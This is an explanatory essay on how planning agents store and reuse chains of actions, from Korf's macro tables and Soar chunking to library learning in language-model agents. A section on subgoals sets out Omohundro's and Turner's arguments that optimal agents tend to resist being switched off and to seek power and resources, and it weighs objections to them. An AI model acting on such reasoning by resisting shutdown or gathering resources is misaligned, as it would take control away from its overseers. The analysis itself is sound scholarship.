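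238 macros are enough to solve the standard Rubik's Cube, which has about 4 × 10¹⁹ positions. The longest macro has 14 moves, and the average solution takes 86.38. In an informal survey, ten people who could solve the cube averaged 125 moves. On the Eight Puzzle, the program averages 39.78 moves, close to the 38 another researcher had measured in people.

Korf also tested whether a program could do without stored sequences and instead measure how close it was to the goal. On a smaller cube with eight pieces, he computed every position's true distance from the solution, which averages 8.76 moves. He then tried four measures of progress, such as the number of pieces in place. None correlated positively with the true distance. The positions that scored as nearly solved were further from the solution than average.

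### Finding the macros

To find its macros, the program starts from the solved puzzle and tries sequences of moves. After each sequence, it checks how many pieces, in the chosen order, are still in place. If the first five are in place and the sixth is not, the sequence belongs in the column for the sixth piece. The row is the position where the sixth piece must start for the macro to put it in place, which the program finds by running the sequence backwards from the solved puzzle. One search from the solved position can therefore fill the whole table.

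Finding long macros this way would take too much search, so the program builds each one from two halves. Suppose two different sequences each start from the solved cube and carry the first five pieces to the same five places. If the program performs one sequence and then reverses the other, those five pieces return to their original places, but other pieces may have moved. The program can build a fourteen-move macro from two seven-move sequences. With ten choices per move, it would try on the order of 10⁷ sequences instead of 10¹⁴.

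The program ran out of memory before it had filled the cube's table. It found the last seven macros by combining ones it already had, which is quick but gives longer sequences than necessary. The whole run took less than fifteen minutes on a computer of the early 1980s.

Korf proved that filling the table takes time of the same order as solving a single puzzle by search with the same subgoals, provided every move can be reversed and the program has enough memory. Storing the chains can therefore start saving time almost immediately. But the solutions can be long because they have to pass through every subgoal. At worst, a solution is as long as the number of pieces multiplied by the greatest distance of any position from the goal. The order of the subgoals also affects the length. When Korf deliberately chose a bad order for the Eight Puzzle, the average solution rose from 39.78 moves to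 58.06.

### Chains that respond to events

A fixed sequence of actions works on a puzzle because every move has a certain result. A traveller who stored the walk to the station as a list of steps and turns would walk into a barrier the first time someone closed a road. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined a more flexible kind of stored chain, which they called an option. It has three parts:

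- I, the set of states in which the agent can start the option. For "go to the station", this might be anywhere in the traveller's town.
- π, a policy that chooses each action from the current state. It takes her along the usual street, or round by another if the usual one is closed.
- β(s), the probability that the option stops in state s. Here it is 1 at the station and 0 on the way.

A single action is an option that lasts one step, and a fixed sequence of actions is an option whose policy does not depend on what happens along the way. Some options also depend on what has happened since they began. For example, the traveller can give up after half an hour.

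To plan with an option, the agent doesn't need to predict every step inside it. It needs to know what the option will cost or earn on the way, and where and when it will stop. Sutton and colleagues put this into two quantities for each state s in which option o can start. The first, r(s, o), is the expected reward along the way. The second covers the states where the option might stop:

p(s′ | s, o) = Σₖ γᵏ P(o stops in s′ after k steps)

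Here γ is the discount factor, so a state that takes longer to reach counts for less. Without discounting, p is the probability of stopping in s′.

An agent that knows these quantities for two options can work them out for doing one after the other. Precup, Sutton and Singh, in *Theoretical Results on Reinforcement Learning with Temporally Abstract Options*, prove that for option a followed by option b,

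r(s, ab) = r(s, a) + Σₓ p(x | s, a) r(x, b)

p(s′ | s, ab) = Σₓ p(x | s, a) p(s′ | x, b)

The sums run over every state x in which the first option might stop. The proof splits the journey where the first option stops and relies on what happens next depending only on x. In the passport case, what happens next would also depend on where the traveller had come from, unless her description of x included the passport.

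Suppose the traveller has stored two options, "walk to the station" and "get from the station to the airport". In the second, she takes the train if it is still there and a taxi if it has gone. The train costs her 1 on her scale and the taxi 4, and she doesn't discount.

| Option | Starting from | Airport by ten | Airport late | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get to the airport | station, in time for the train | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
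| Get to the airport | station, after the train has left | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Walk, then get to the airport | home | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1.15 |

The walk gets her there in time with probability 0.95 and costs nothing. The last row is therefore the average of the two above it, weighted by 0.95 and 0.05. Being at the airport by ten is worth 81, so the joined option is worth 0.875 × 81 − 1.15, or about 69.7. She can store the last row and treat the whole trip to the airport as a single action.

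Discounting works without a separate record of how long each option takes. With γ at 0.9, discounting over a two-step walk reduces its probability from 0.95 to about 0.77, and discounting over a three-step train ride reduces its probability from 0.9 to about 0.66. Their product is about 0.50, the same as discounting the full probability of 0.855 over all five steps.

Precup and colleagues also prove that an accurate model of an option never predicts more value than the agent can achieve. Adding options with accurate models to the agent's individual actions therefore can't make it overvalue a state. An agent that plans only with these options may miss a better course of action, but it still gets the value its plan predicts.

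Sutton and colleagues tried this in a small simulated world of four rooms joined by hallways. The agent could move one cell at a time or use one of eight stored options, each of which took it from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two hallways. When the goal was a hallway, planning with single moves spread accurate values one cell further from the goal in each round. Planning with the options gave every state an accurate value after two rounds. Each round also took less computation, because the agent compared two options with two possible results each, instead of four moves with four possible results.

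This was a favourable case because the goal was a place where the options already stopped. When the experimenters put the goal in the middle of a room, the options alone could never take the agent there. With both options and single moves, planning spread cell by cell until it reached a hallway, then room by room. By the fourth round, the values were close to correct everywhere.

A stored chain can save planning without committing the agent to every step, because the agent can stop an option before finishing it. While walking to the station, the traveller can compare the value of carrying on with the value of choosing again. If a friend pulls up and offers her a lift, choosing again is better, and she stops walking. Sutton and colleagues prove that an agent that switches whenever choosing again has the higher value does at least as well as one that always finishes what it started.

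### When the store slows the agent down

An agent with many stored chains has more choices at every step. In the earlier problem of twelve steps with ten choices at each, blind search covered 10¹² sequences. A stored chain that replaces four of those steps with one shortens the solution to nine steps. If the agent has only that chain, it has eleven choices per step and searches about 2.4 × 10⁹ sequences. But if it has twelve stored chains that it can try anywhere, and only that one helps, it searches 22⁹ sequences, or about 1.2 × 10¹², which is more than it would search with no stored chains. On a problem where none of the twelve helps, it searches nearly 13,000 times as many sequences as it would without them.

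Even an agent that doesn't try every stored chain has to find out which ones apply. This became a serious difficulty in the 1980s for PRODIGY, a planning program developed at Carnegie Mellon University. After solving a problem, PRODIGY worked out why a choice had succeeded or failed and turned the explanation into a general rule for later choices, a method called explanation-based learning. At every later decision, it had to check whether the conditions of each rule held. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) therefore stated in *Acquiring effective search control rules* that using a rule must save more work in total than it takes to test whether the rule applies.

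For a single stored chain, this gives

s × f > c

- s is the average time the chain saves when the agent uses it.
- f is how often the agent uses it, per problem.
- c is the time the agent spends, per problem, checking whether the chain applies.

Suppose an agent takes 10 seconds to solve a typical problem and makes 50 decisions along the way. Checking one stored chain takes a thousandth of a second, so checking it at every decision adds 0.05 seconds per problem, which is c. A chain that saves 2 seconds and is useful in one problem out of 20 is worth keeping, because it saves 0.1 seconds per problem on average, which is more than c. If it is useful in only one problem out of 50, it saves an average of 0.04 seconds, which is less than c, and the agent should delete it.

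Suppose the agent keeps every chain, so it has 40 useful ones and 360 that save 2 seconds but apply to only one problem in a thousand.

| Chains kept | Time saved per problem | Time spent checking | Total time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10 seconds |
| The 40 useful ones | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 8 seconds |
| All 400 | 4.7 seconds | 20 seconds | 25.3 seconds |

The real result would probably be worse, because two chains that shorten the same part of a problem can't both save the full amount, yet the agent spends time checking both. The agent also has to recover the time it spent finding and storing each chain. If that took 30 seconds and the chain saves a net 0.05 seconds per problem, the agent needs 600 problems to make up the time.

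Researchers call this the utility problem. Steven Minton, in *Quantitative Results Concerning the Utility of Explanation-Based Learning* (1990), measured it on randomly generated problems in three domains (stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop). The program, PRODIGY, used its training problems to estimate how much time each rule saved on average, how often it was used, and how long it took to match. It discarded rules that took more time than they saved. With those rules removed, learning made PRODIGY faster in these domains. The estimates were not fully reliable, however, because PRODIGY could credit poor rules with some of the savings that came from good ones.

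Success in three domains doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* notes that explanation-based learning fails to speed up some problems, and argues that its success depends on finding explanations that aren't recursive, meaning they don't repeatedly apply the same reasoning. Suppose a program learns why it can't yet move the bottom block of a stack. In a stack of three, the reason is that the second block is on the first and the third is on the second. A rule built from that explanation covers stacks of three, so the program needs separate rules for stacks of four and five, and its store of rules grows while each rule applies less often.

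Programmers can also reduce the time spent matching rules. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* describes a learning method in which using a rule provably never takes more computation than the problem solving it replaces. This deals with single rules that are very slow to check, but the time spent checking many quick rules can still add up. Korf's table largely avoids this problem because the program looks up the position of one piece and finds the only macro it needs. This works because the puzzle has a complete and fixed set of cases. A traveller's trips have no such set, so she has to recognise when an old plan fits a new trip.

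### Reuse by language-model agents

Agents built on large language models can store chains in words or code. LEGO-Prover, for example, writes formal mathematical proofs and saves lemmas (small proven results) for use in later proofs. TroVE writes short Python programs to answer mathematics questions and saves helper functions. Both had higher reported accuracy than systems without such a library.

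Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked whether reuse was the reason. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but in the published records of its successful attempts, only 1,233 appeared in the instructions given to the model that wrote the final proofs. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none in three. Even when the researchers counted lemmas that kept only their name, they found six that were reused, each once.

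TroVE did little better when rerun on 3,201 test questions. It saved 15 functions and reused two of them in correct answers, a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice. That is about one successful reuse per thousand questions, so for the library to be worthwhile, each reuse would have to save about a thousand times the work of maintaining and consulting it for one question.

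A library could also help if a model learns from a stored lemma without copying it. To test this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave LEGO-Prover a separate library for each problem, so nothing could carry over. In two trials on twelve problems, this version solved only one fewer than the original. When they stopped TroVE from using its library but let it make the same number of attempts in other ways, its accuracy on number theory questions rose from 25.8 to 29.0 per cent. They attribute most of the original gains to repeated attempts, self-correction and, in TroVE's case, choosing the answer that most attempts agreed on.

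The LEGO-Prover trial was small, and the researchers note that using only some of the problems put library learning at a disadvantage. They also suspect that the questions given to TroVE had too little in common for new functions to help, especially since Python's standard libraries already cover much of what the questions share.

A later study by the same group, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), examined partial reuse in LEGO-Prover more closely. It counts a "soft use" when a proof resembles a lemma the program retrieved, and "soft reuse" when proofs of different problems resemble the same retrieved lemma. As the researchers required a closer resemblance, soft reuse fell to zero, while 30 to 40 per cent of solved problems still showed soft use. This suggests that the lemmas resembled steps in the proofs but were too specific to help with other problems. The study also found that LEGO-Prover's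 advantage over simply prompting the model disappeared when both had the same amount of computation.

Two other studies from 2025 report gains from storing more general advice. In *Metacognitive Reuse*, Aniket Didolkar and colleagues had a language model read its earlier solutions and write a short, named instruction, called a "behaviour", for each step that kept recurring. When the model received relevant behaviours with a new mathematics problem, it used up to 46 per cent fewer tokens (pieces of words) in its reasoning, with equal or better accuracy. In another test, a model that used behaviours from its own earlier attempts was up to 10 per cent more accurate than one that criticised and revised its answers.

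*ReasoningBank*, by Siru Ouyang and colleagues, tested agents that browse websites and repair software. After each task, the agent judged whether it had succeeded and wrote down a general lesson from the success or failure. It retrieved relevant lessons before later tasks. These agents succeeded more often and took fewer steps than agents that stored complete records of past tasks or only the routines that had worked.

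These results are compatible with the findings about LEGO-Prover and TroVE because the studies measured different things. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues traced individual lemmas and functions from one solution to another. The other two studies measured whether agents did better, or did as well with less reasoning, when they had stored advice. A lesson such as "check the filters before reading the search results" can help on many websites without leaving a recognisable phrase in the agent's work. It can also apply far more often than a lemma about one equation.

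However, better performance alone doesn't show that the content of the advice was responsible, because any prompt that encourages a model to work briskly might reduce its token count. Giving the model unrelated behaviours of the same length would help separate the two explanations. As with matching in earlier systems, using stored advice also takes computation, because the agent has to search for relevant items and read them. The 46 per cent figure covers only the reasoning the model produces, so a full comparison would include this extra computation.

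Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o-mini and TroVE with a seven-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama. Both models are much weaker than the leading models of 2026, and they suggested that GPT-4o-mini might have been too weak to use what it was given. Their results are good evidence about those two systems and a good reason not to infer reuse from accuracy, but they can't establish how much a current agent would reuse.

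### Subgoals that serve many final goals

Advice applies most often when it doesn't depend on a particular final goal. The global heuristics that Yudkowsky described in 2002, such as leaving a margin for error, are of this kind. The traveller can use that one for trains, budgets and cooking. It may help her only a little each time, but she can use it almost every day.

Curiosity is Yudkowsky's most general example. An agent that explores has the subgoal of learning whatever will turn out to be worth knowing, although it doesn't yet know what that is. The knowledge gets its value from future goals. Making a plan can also be a subgoal, since the agent needs a plan to reach its objective.

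In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems to try to improve themselves, keep their goals unchanged, protect themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. It has a reason to resist being switched off, because it would then play no more chess, and a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it play better.

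In terms of the Bellman equation, Omohundro's claim is that some states have a high V for nearly every choice of R. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define the power of a state as, roughly, the average value an agent can obtain from it across many possible reward functions. Their theorem compares two actions. Suppose the outcomes the agent can reach after the first action include a matching copy of everything it can reach after the second, plus others. Take any reward function and consider all the ways of reassigning its values to different states. Under certain conditions, the first action is optimal for at least as many of these reassignments as the second.

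Suppose an agent can stay at home or go to the airport, and from the airport it can fly to any of three cities. It cares only about where it ends up, and gives each of the four possible endpoints a different value. There are 24 ways to assign the four values, and in 18 of them the highest value goes to one of the cities. Going to the airport is therefore the best first step for three quarters of these possible agents, although none of them values the airport itself. If we replace "stay at home" with "be switched off", staying on is the best first step for the same three quarters.

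The result depends on how we describe the outcomes. If the agent could read, sleep or paint at home, and cared which, there would be three outcomes on each side, and staying at home would be best for half the assignments. The theorem also counts all reassignments equally, whereas designers choose and train for particular goals. And it concerns optimal policies, so it isn't enough to predict what a trained system will do.

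The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the broader claim in *Instrumental Divergence* by asking what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to choose. He found that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more options later.

The first tendency arises because a gamble between two outcomes is worth something between the two, so it can't be better than both. If the agent could have either outcome for certain, the gamble is never the single best choice, whatever values the agent assigns to the outcomes. The second arises because an agent whose desires changed would later choose by different standards, and would probably do less for its current desires. The third is close to Turner's result.

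Gallow found no general tendency towards the other subgoals on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources and improving oneself. More resources often give an agent more choices, but whether they do depends on the decision it faces. He concluded that the tendencies he did find give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

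An agent can also tend towards a choice and still be unlikely to make it. Suppose an agent has 100 possible first steps, of which 99 lead to one outcome each and one leads to a choice of three. If it assigns values to all 102 outcomes at random, the step with three outcomes is three times as likely to be best as any other step, but it is best only about 3 per cent of the time.

Omohundro could reply that he was not describing agents with random desires. Many goals that people might give a machine, such as making money or proving theorems, have no natural end, and more resources would help with nearly all of them. His argument is stronger for those goals, but it then depends on which goals designers choose and what their machines can do.

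An agent deciding which subgoals to store has an easier problem, because it can learn what its tasks are like. If the traveller flies abroad ten times a year, she has good reason to keep her passport valid and some money in the bank. She can estimate how often each will help from her own trips, without considering every journey a person might want to make.

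## When a stored chain can safely be reused

The traveller can estimate from past trips how often a stored plan will help her, but she can't be sure it will work this time. By contrast, a mathematician who has proved the lemma that every number divisible by 6 is even can reuse it for 48 or 6,000,000, and nothing else she learns about either number will overturn the result.

The belief that the 8:50 train reaches the airport by ten is less secure. It may be right on nine mornings in ten, but the traveller has to drop it if she hears that the drivers are on strike, even though everything she knew before is still true. Logicians call reasoning monotonic if adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. The reasoning behind the lemma is monotonic because its premises state everything it depends on. The traveller's belief also depends on things she has never listed, such as the drivers turning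 up for work.

An agent can make a stored chain more like a lemma by listing the conditions the chain depends on and checking that they hold before each use. Computer scientists worked out rules for doing this with programs, and most of those rules also apply to plans.

### Joining two steps

The computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), introduced the notation

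P {Q} R

It means that if P is true before the program Q runs, then R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition. His rule of composition lets a programmer join two programs when the first guarantees what the second requires:

If P {Q₁} R₁ and R₁ {Q₂} R, then P {Q₁; Q₂} R

For the traveller, on a morning when every step works as expected:

- at home by 8:40 {walk} at the station by 8:50
- at the station by 8:50 {take the train} at the airport by ten
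- therefore, at home by 8:40 {walk; take the train} at the airport by ten

Under the rule of consequence, a step may guarantee more than the next one requires, but not less. If cycling gets someone to the station by 8:45, they are also there by 8:50, so cycling can be joined to a step that requires arrival by 8:50. The statement that they will then catch the train must also hold for every way of being at the station by 8:50. When the links are uncertain, the corresponding requirement is screening off, which means that once they are at the station by 8:50, how they got there doesn't change their probability of catching the train.

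Hoare pointed out that once a programmer has proved such a statement about a subroutine, they can use it as a lemma in the proof of any program that calls the subroutine. The programmer can also swap the subroutine for another that satisfies the same statement, much as the traveller can cycle instead of walking.

Hoare's worked example is a program that divides x by y using repeated subtraction. To divide 17 by 5, it starts with a remainder r of 17 and a quotient q of 0. While r is at least 5, it subtracts 5 from r and adds 1 to q, so r goes through 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q goes from 0 to 3. At every stage 17 = r + 5q, and when the program stops, r is less than 5. He proves the general result by showing that each pass preserves the equation x = r + yq, so he doesn't have to follow the passes one at a time.

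The proof allows y to be 0, in which case the program keeps subtracting 0 and never finishes. The theorem is still true, because it describes only what holds when the program finishes. Likewise, "if the train arrives, she will be at the airport" remains true when the train has broken down. Hoare acknowledged that his rules give no basis for proving that a program finishes.

A proof can also depend on the machine. Computers store whole numbers only up to some maximum, and adding 1 to that maximum may give 0, leave the number unchanged or stop the program, depending on the machine's design. If a proof relies on one of these behaviours, Hoare requires the programmer to state it as a precondition. The program can then move safely to any machine that behaves the same way, and the programmer can use the proof to find the parts that need to change for other machines.

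He contrasted this with the usual practice of testing a program on a range of cases and, after enough successes, believing it will always work. The traveller's confidence in the train also comes from past successes. She can't turn them into a proof, but she can note what her successful trips had in common, such as being on weekdays.

### Leaving everything else alone

The traveller can't add boarding to the chain yet, because boarding requires her to be at the airport by ten with her passport, and the statement about the train covers only her arrival. She had the passport when she left home, but the composition rule doesn't let her conclude that she still has it. She could work out a new statement about the train for each thing she carries, such as her passport, the £50 for her visa fee and her laptop, but then she would be reusing very little.

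Peter O'Hearn, John Reynolds and Hongseok Yang dealt with this problem for programs in 2001 with the frame rule. In the notation now usual, which puts the conditions in braces, it is

If {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

C is the program, and R is any extra condition that mentions no variable C changes. The symbol ∗ means that the two conditions hold for separate parts of the computer's memory. If R is "the passport is in her bag", the traveller can add it to both the starting and ending conditions in the statement about the train without examining the journey again.

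The word "separate" matters because two names can refer to the same place in memory. Changing the value under one name then changes it under the other, even if the other name never appears in the program. A similar problem arises with money. Suppose a taxi and a visa each cost £50 in cash. If an ordinary "and" joins the two conditions, the same banknotes could satisfy both. With ∗, the traveller needs a separate £50 for each. If she has only £50 altogether, the precondition is false and the rule yields no plan.

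In O'Hearn, Reynolds and Yang's system, proving {P} C {Q} also proves that C touches no existing memory outside the part that P describes. An agent that acts in the world usually can't prove that its actions will leave everything else unchanged, so it has to assume this. The traveller, for example, can't prove that she will still have her bag after the train ride, because someone might steal it.

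STRIPS, a planning program for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, described each action by its preconditions, a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. It assumed that the action left every fact not on the delete list unchanged. A plan built this way can fail if a delete list omits a fact that the action makes false.

### Working out what a plan needs

An agent can compute the preconditions of a whole plan by working backwards from the end. If a program adds 3 to x and the programmer wants x to be at least 10 afterwards, x must be at least 7 beforehand. Hoare's rule for assignments also works backwards.

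For actions like those in STRIPS, let G be the facts the agent wants after action a. If a deletes none of them, then the facts it needs beforehand are

(G − add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

This removes from G whatever the action will supply and adds the action's own preconditions. The agent then uses the result as the new G for the previous action. Suppose the traveller needs a ticket for the train, and her passport and £50 to enter the country. The table shows, from top to bottom, how she works backwards from the meeting.

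| Steps still to take | What must be true first |
|---|---|
| None | at the meeting |
| Fly and enter the country | on the plane, passport, £50 |
| Board, then the step above | at the airport by ten, passport, £50 |
| Take the train, then the steps above | at the station in time, train ticket, passport, £50 |
| Walk, then the steps above | at home by 8:40, train ticket, passport, £50 |

The calculation drops the train ticket once the train ride is over and never includes her umbrella. When she planned to leave from her office, she had to notice for herself that "at the airport" left out the passport. If each action had a complete list of preconditions, the calculation would have added the passport for her.

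### Triangle tables

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, stored these conditions in a triangle table, which let a robot find its place in a plan after something unexpected had happened. The table has a row for each step and shows where each fact comes from. The traveller's table below includes only the facts that some step needs.

| Step | True at the start | Added by walking | Added by the train | Added by boarding | Added by flying |
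|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | at home by 8:40 | | | | |
| Take the train | train ticket | at the station in time | | | |
| Board | passport | | at the airport by ten | | |
| Fly and enter | passport, £50 | | | on the plane | |
| Finished | | | | | at the meeting |

To check whether she can carry on from boarding, she takes the "Board" row and every row below it, and looks only at the columns for what was true at the start and what the earlier steps added. This rectangle, which Fikes and colleagues call a kernel, contains "passport", "at the airport by ten" and "£50", the same facts the backward calculation gave. If every fact in a kernel is true, the plan will work from that row onward, so long as the descriptions of the actions are right.

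A program called PLANEX used the kernels to run the plan. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) had described an early version that carried out only the part of a plan still necessary for the task. Before each action, PLANEX checked the kernels from the goal backwards, stopped at the first one that was true, and performed the next action in that row.

Suppose a friend drives the traveller to the airport. She can continue from the boarding step even though she never took the train, because the kernel for boarding is true. If she does take the train and it turns back, leaving her at the station in time for another, the kernel for the train is true again and she repeats that step. If someone steals her £50 on the way, no kernel is true and she has to replan. Fikes and colleagues found that a few extra actions were typically enough to get back onto the old plan.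 The traveller, for example, could withdraw more money from a cash machine.

PLANEX also corrected some of the planner's mistakes because it looked for the latest usable row. STRIPS occasionally produced a plan in which one action exactly undid the one before. PLANEX would skip both actions, since the state after them was the same as the state before. But it checked the kernels against the robot's internal model of the world, so a false entry in the model could make a useless plan look usable.

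### Making a plan general

A robot has little use for a plan that moves one particular box through one particular door. In the main example that Fikes and colleagues give, the robot goes from room 1 into room 2 and pushes a box back into room 1. The simplest way to generalise this plan would be to replace each name with a variable throughout, but the result can be too general or too narrow. It is too general if some of the names are essential, for instance if the robot has a special push that works only from room 2. It may be too narrow because it uses the same variable for the room where the robot starts and the room where the box ends up, and nothing requires these to be the same room.

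Their program therefore replaces each occurrence of a name with its own variable, then repeats the proof that each action's preconditions hold. If the proof requires two variables to be the same, the program merges them. Here, the room the robot enters must be the room with the box in it. The starting room and the destination can differ, so the stored plan also covers starting in one room, fetching a box from a second and taking it to a third.

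This procedure still produced false plans at first. For example, a plan may push box 1 to one place and box 2 to another. When variables replace the two boxes, nothing in the preconditions prevents both variables from standing for the same box, and the generalised table then shows that box in two places at once. The original plan relied on the boxes being different, but this didn't need to be recorded because they had different names. Fikes and colleagues repaired the table by recording that the first box stays where the robot put it only if the second box is a different one.

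Planning researchers still use these methods. A recent blog post with the same title as the 1972 paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describes work for the AAAI 2026 conference that combines backward computation with replacing names by variables. According to the post, a self-described advert for the work, the resulting policies outperform the best current planners.

### Chunking in Soar

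Soar is a program for modelling general intelligence that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s. When its existing rules don't settle what to do next, it sets up a subgoal with a separate working area and reasons there until it produces a result for the original problem. It then stores a rule that goes straight from the problem to that result, a process called chunking.

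*Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the Soar manual, describes how Soar turns a chain of reasoning into a single rule. Soar traces back from the result through the rules that produced it to facts that belonged to the original problem. These facts become the conditions of a new rule, called a chunk, and the result becomes its action. Soar replaces particular objects with variables wherever the reasoning allows. The next time the conditions hold, Soar gets the answer in one step.

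How general the chunk is depends on how much the program recorded about its own reasoning. To take 7 from 500, a pupil borrows across a zero, turning the 5 into 4 and the middle 0 into 9, and writes 3 in the last column. An older version of Soar recorded only which facts had matched, so it learned a rule for those exact digits, and its arithmetic program learned 1,263 such rules. The newer version also records why they matched: the top digit was smaller than the bottom one, the next top digit to the left was less than 1, and the one after that was at least 1. The same arithmetic program therefore learns 8 rules.

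The manual defines a correct chunk as one that gives exactly the results the original reasoning would have given, so Soar should reason its way to the same answer with the chunk switched off. A chunk is over-general if it can apply in situations where the original reasoning would never have taken place. Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell reported in 1986 that Soar sometimes learned over-general chunks, and the current manual lists several causes. The table gives examples of what a traveller who learned this way might store.

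| What her reasoning relied on | The rule she stores | When the rule misleads her |
|---|---|---|
| Her list of today's problems didn't include a strike | Take the train | There is a strike |
| She had ruled out everything cheaper than a taxi | At the station, take a taxi | The train is running |
| She remembered that the airport train uses platform 2 | Board the train at platform 2 | The railway has changed the platform |
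| She tossed a coin between two trains | Take the slower train | The coin would have come down the other way |

In the strike example, she relied on something being absent from her working notes. Soar can record that a fact was absent from the original problem, but it has no general way to state when its own reasoning would fail to produce a fact. By default, it still learns rules from reasoning that relied on that kind of absence. The user can turn on a filter that rejects these rules, but some agents rely on absences so often that they would learn nothing with the filter on.

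The taxi was right only as a last resort. The rules that rank one action above another may contain part of the reason why the result is correct, but Soar leaves them out of its chunks unless the user changes a setting. Including them takes computation, and not every agent needs them. The platform came from long-term memory, and Soar treats a memory recalled during a subgoal as part of the subgoal's own workings, so the chunk's conditions don't include it. Soar solves the problem itself only for the coin, by detecting the random choice and not learning a rule from it.

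A chunk can also be incorrect without being over-general. Suppose two colleagues own cars. The traveller originally notes that a lift is available, then sends one request. A chunk that skips this note may match once for each car and send two requests.

Recording more can make a chunk too narrow. Suppose Soar adds two numbers during a subgoal and continues only if the total is less than 5. Soar's rules can't include a sum among their conditions, so if the numbers were 1 and 3, the chunk will apply only to 1 and 3. This keeps the chunk correct, but Soar has to work out 2 and 2 separately.

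### Keeping track of assumptions

The rule about platform 2 may have been correct when the traveller stored it, and failed later because the world changed. Checking the rule's conditions won't help her if the platform isn't among them. She needs a record of which facts each conclusion depends on, so that she can withdraw the right conclusions when a fact changes.

In 1979 Jon Doyle described a program called a truth maintenance system, which keeps such a record. For each belief, it stores one or more justifications, each listing which other beliefs must be present and which must be absent. The traveller might believe the train will run because today is a weekday and she has no belief that there is a strike. When she hears about a strike, the system withdraws "the train will run" and then everything that rested only on it, such as "leave the house by 8:40". It keeps her belief that her passport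 is in her bag. If the strike ends, the system can restore the withdrawn beliefs without working them out again.

If a belief has two justifications, the system can keep it when one is lost. The traveller may expect to reach the airport by ten because she can take either the train or a taxi, and the strike rules out only the train. The system also has to reject circular support. If her only reason to believe the train is coming is that people are waiting, and her only reason to believe people are waiting is that the train is coming, neither belief is justified.

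When the beliefs contradict one another, Doyle's system traces the contradiction back to the assumptions behind it and gives up one of them. It holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time, so an agent that wants to compare two plans with different assumptions has to switch back and forth. Johan de Kleer's assumption-based system of 1986 avoids this by labelling each conclusion with every minimal set of assumptions that would support it. In the case of the £50 visa fee, the labels might look like this:

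| Conclusion | Sets of assumptions that support it |
|---|---|
| At the airport by ten | {trains running}; {new road open} |
| At the airport by ten with £50 in cash | {trains running}; {new road open, taxi takes cards} |
| Has to leave home by 8:40 | {trains running} |

On the morning of a strike, the traveller crosses out every set of assumptions that includes "trains running". She can still reach the airport, but she keeps her £50 only if the taxi takes cards. The labels let her compare both plans without redoing the reasoning. They can become very long, because 20 assumptions have more than a million possible combinations.

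Neither system can withdraw a belief when an unrecorded assumption behind it fails, and someone still has to find out about the strike and enter it. Soar has a limited version of the same idea. When learning is off, it builds temporary rules called justifications and deletes each one as soon as its conditions stop matching. A chunk stays in memory even then, so its conditions have to cover everything that could make it wrong.

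### Correct parts in the wrong whole

A stored chain can meet all these requirements and still be a poor choice. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) examines how this happens when an agent learns each part of a task separately.

MAXQ splits the value of a task into the reward expected while a part runs and the reward expected after it ends. In one example, a simulated taxi is one move from a passenger, and the destination is seven moves from the pick-up point. Every move gives a reward of −1, as do the pick-up and the set-down, and the delivery adds 20, so the whole job is worth 10. MAXQ stores this as −1 for driving to the passenger, −1 for completing the pick-up and 12 for the rest of the job. The reward for driving to a place is the same whether the taxi is going there to fetch someone or to deliver them, so the program can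 store it once. The other two numbers depend on why the taxi is driving there.

Dietterich distinguishes hierarchical optimality from recursive optimality. A policy is hierarchically optimal if no other policy with the same division into subtasks gets more reward. It is recursively optimal if the policy for each subtask is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. Dietterich designed MAXQ for recursive optimality, the weaker standard, because an agent can then solve a subtask without knowing what it will be used for, which makes the subtask easier to share between tasks.

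Dietterich gives an example in which a subtask makes the whole route longer. A robot is in a room with two doors, and the goal is in the next room. The subtask "leave the room" counts both doors as equally good, so the robot learns to use the nearer one. But the goal is two moves away from just outside the upper door and six from just outside the lower door. If the robot is two moves from getting out by the lower door and four from getting out by the upper one, it leaves by the lower door and reaches the goal in eight moves. Going through the upper door would have taken six.

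The subtask takes the robot to a doorway by the shortest route, but its score leaves out the distance from there to the goal. A programmer can correct this by giving the upper exit a value of −2 and the lower exit −6. The lower route then scores −8 and the upper route −6, so the robot takes the upper route. Wen and colleagues used such sets of exit values, called exit profiles, for planning. These values tie the subtask to one goal. If the goal moved next to the lower door, the same values could send the robot the wrong way.

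An agent can also find the exit values by guessing them, solving the subtasks, correcting the guesses and solving the subtasks again. According to Dietterich, Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin proved in 1995 that this leads to a hierarchically optimal policy. But the agent has to solve the problem repeatedly, so this isn't always faster than solving the undivided problem once. In practice, Dietterich gave every successful ending the same value and every other ending a large penalty. For a subtask that needs finer distinctions, he suggests storing a few versions with different exit values and letting the agent learn which to use.

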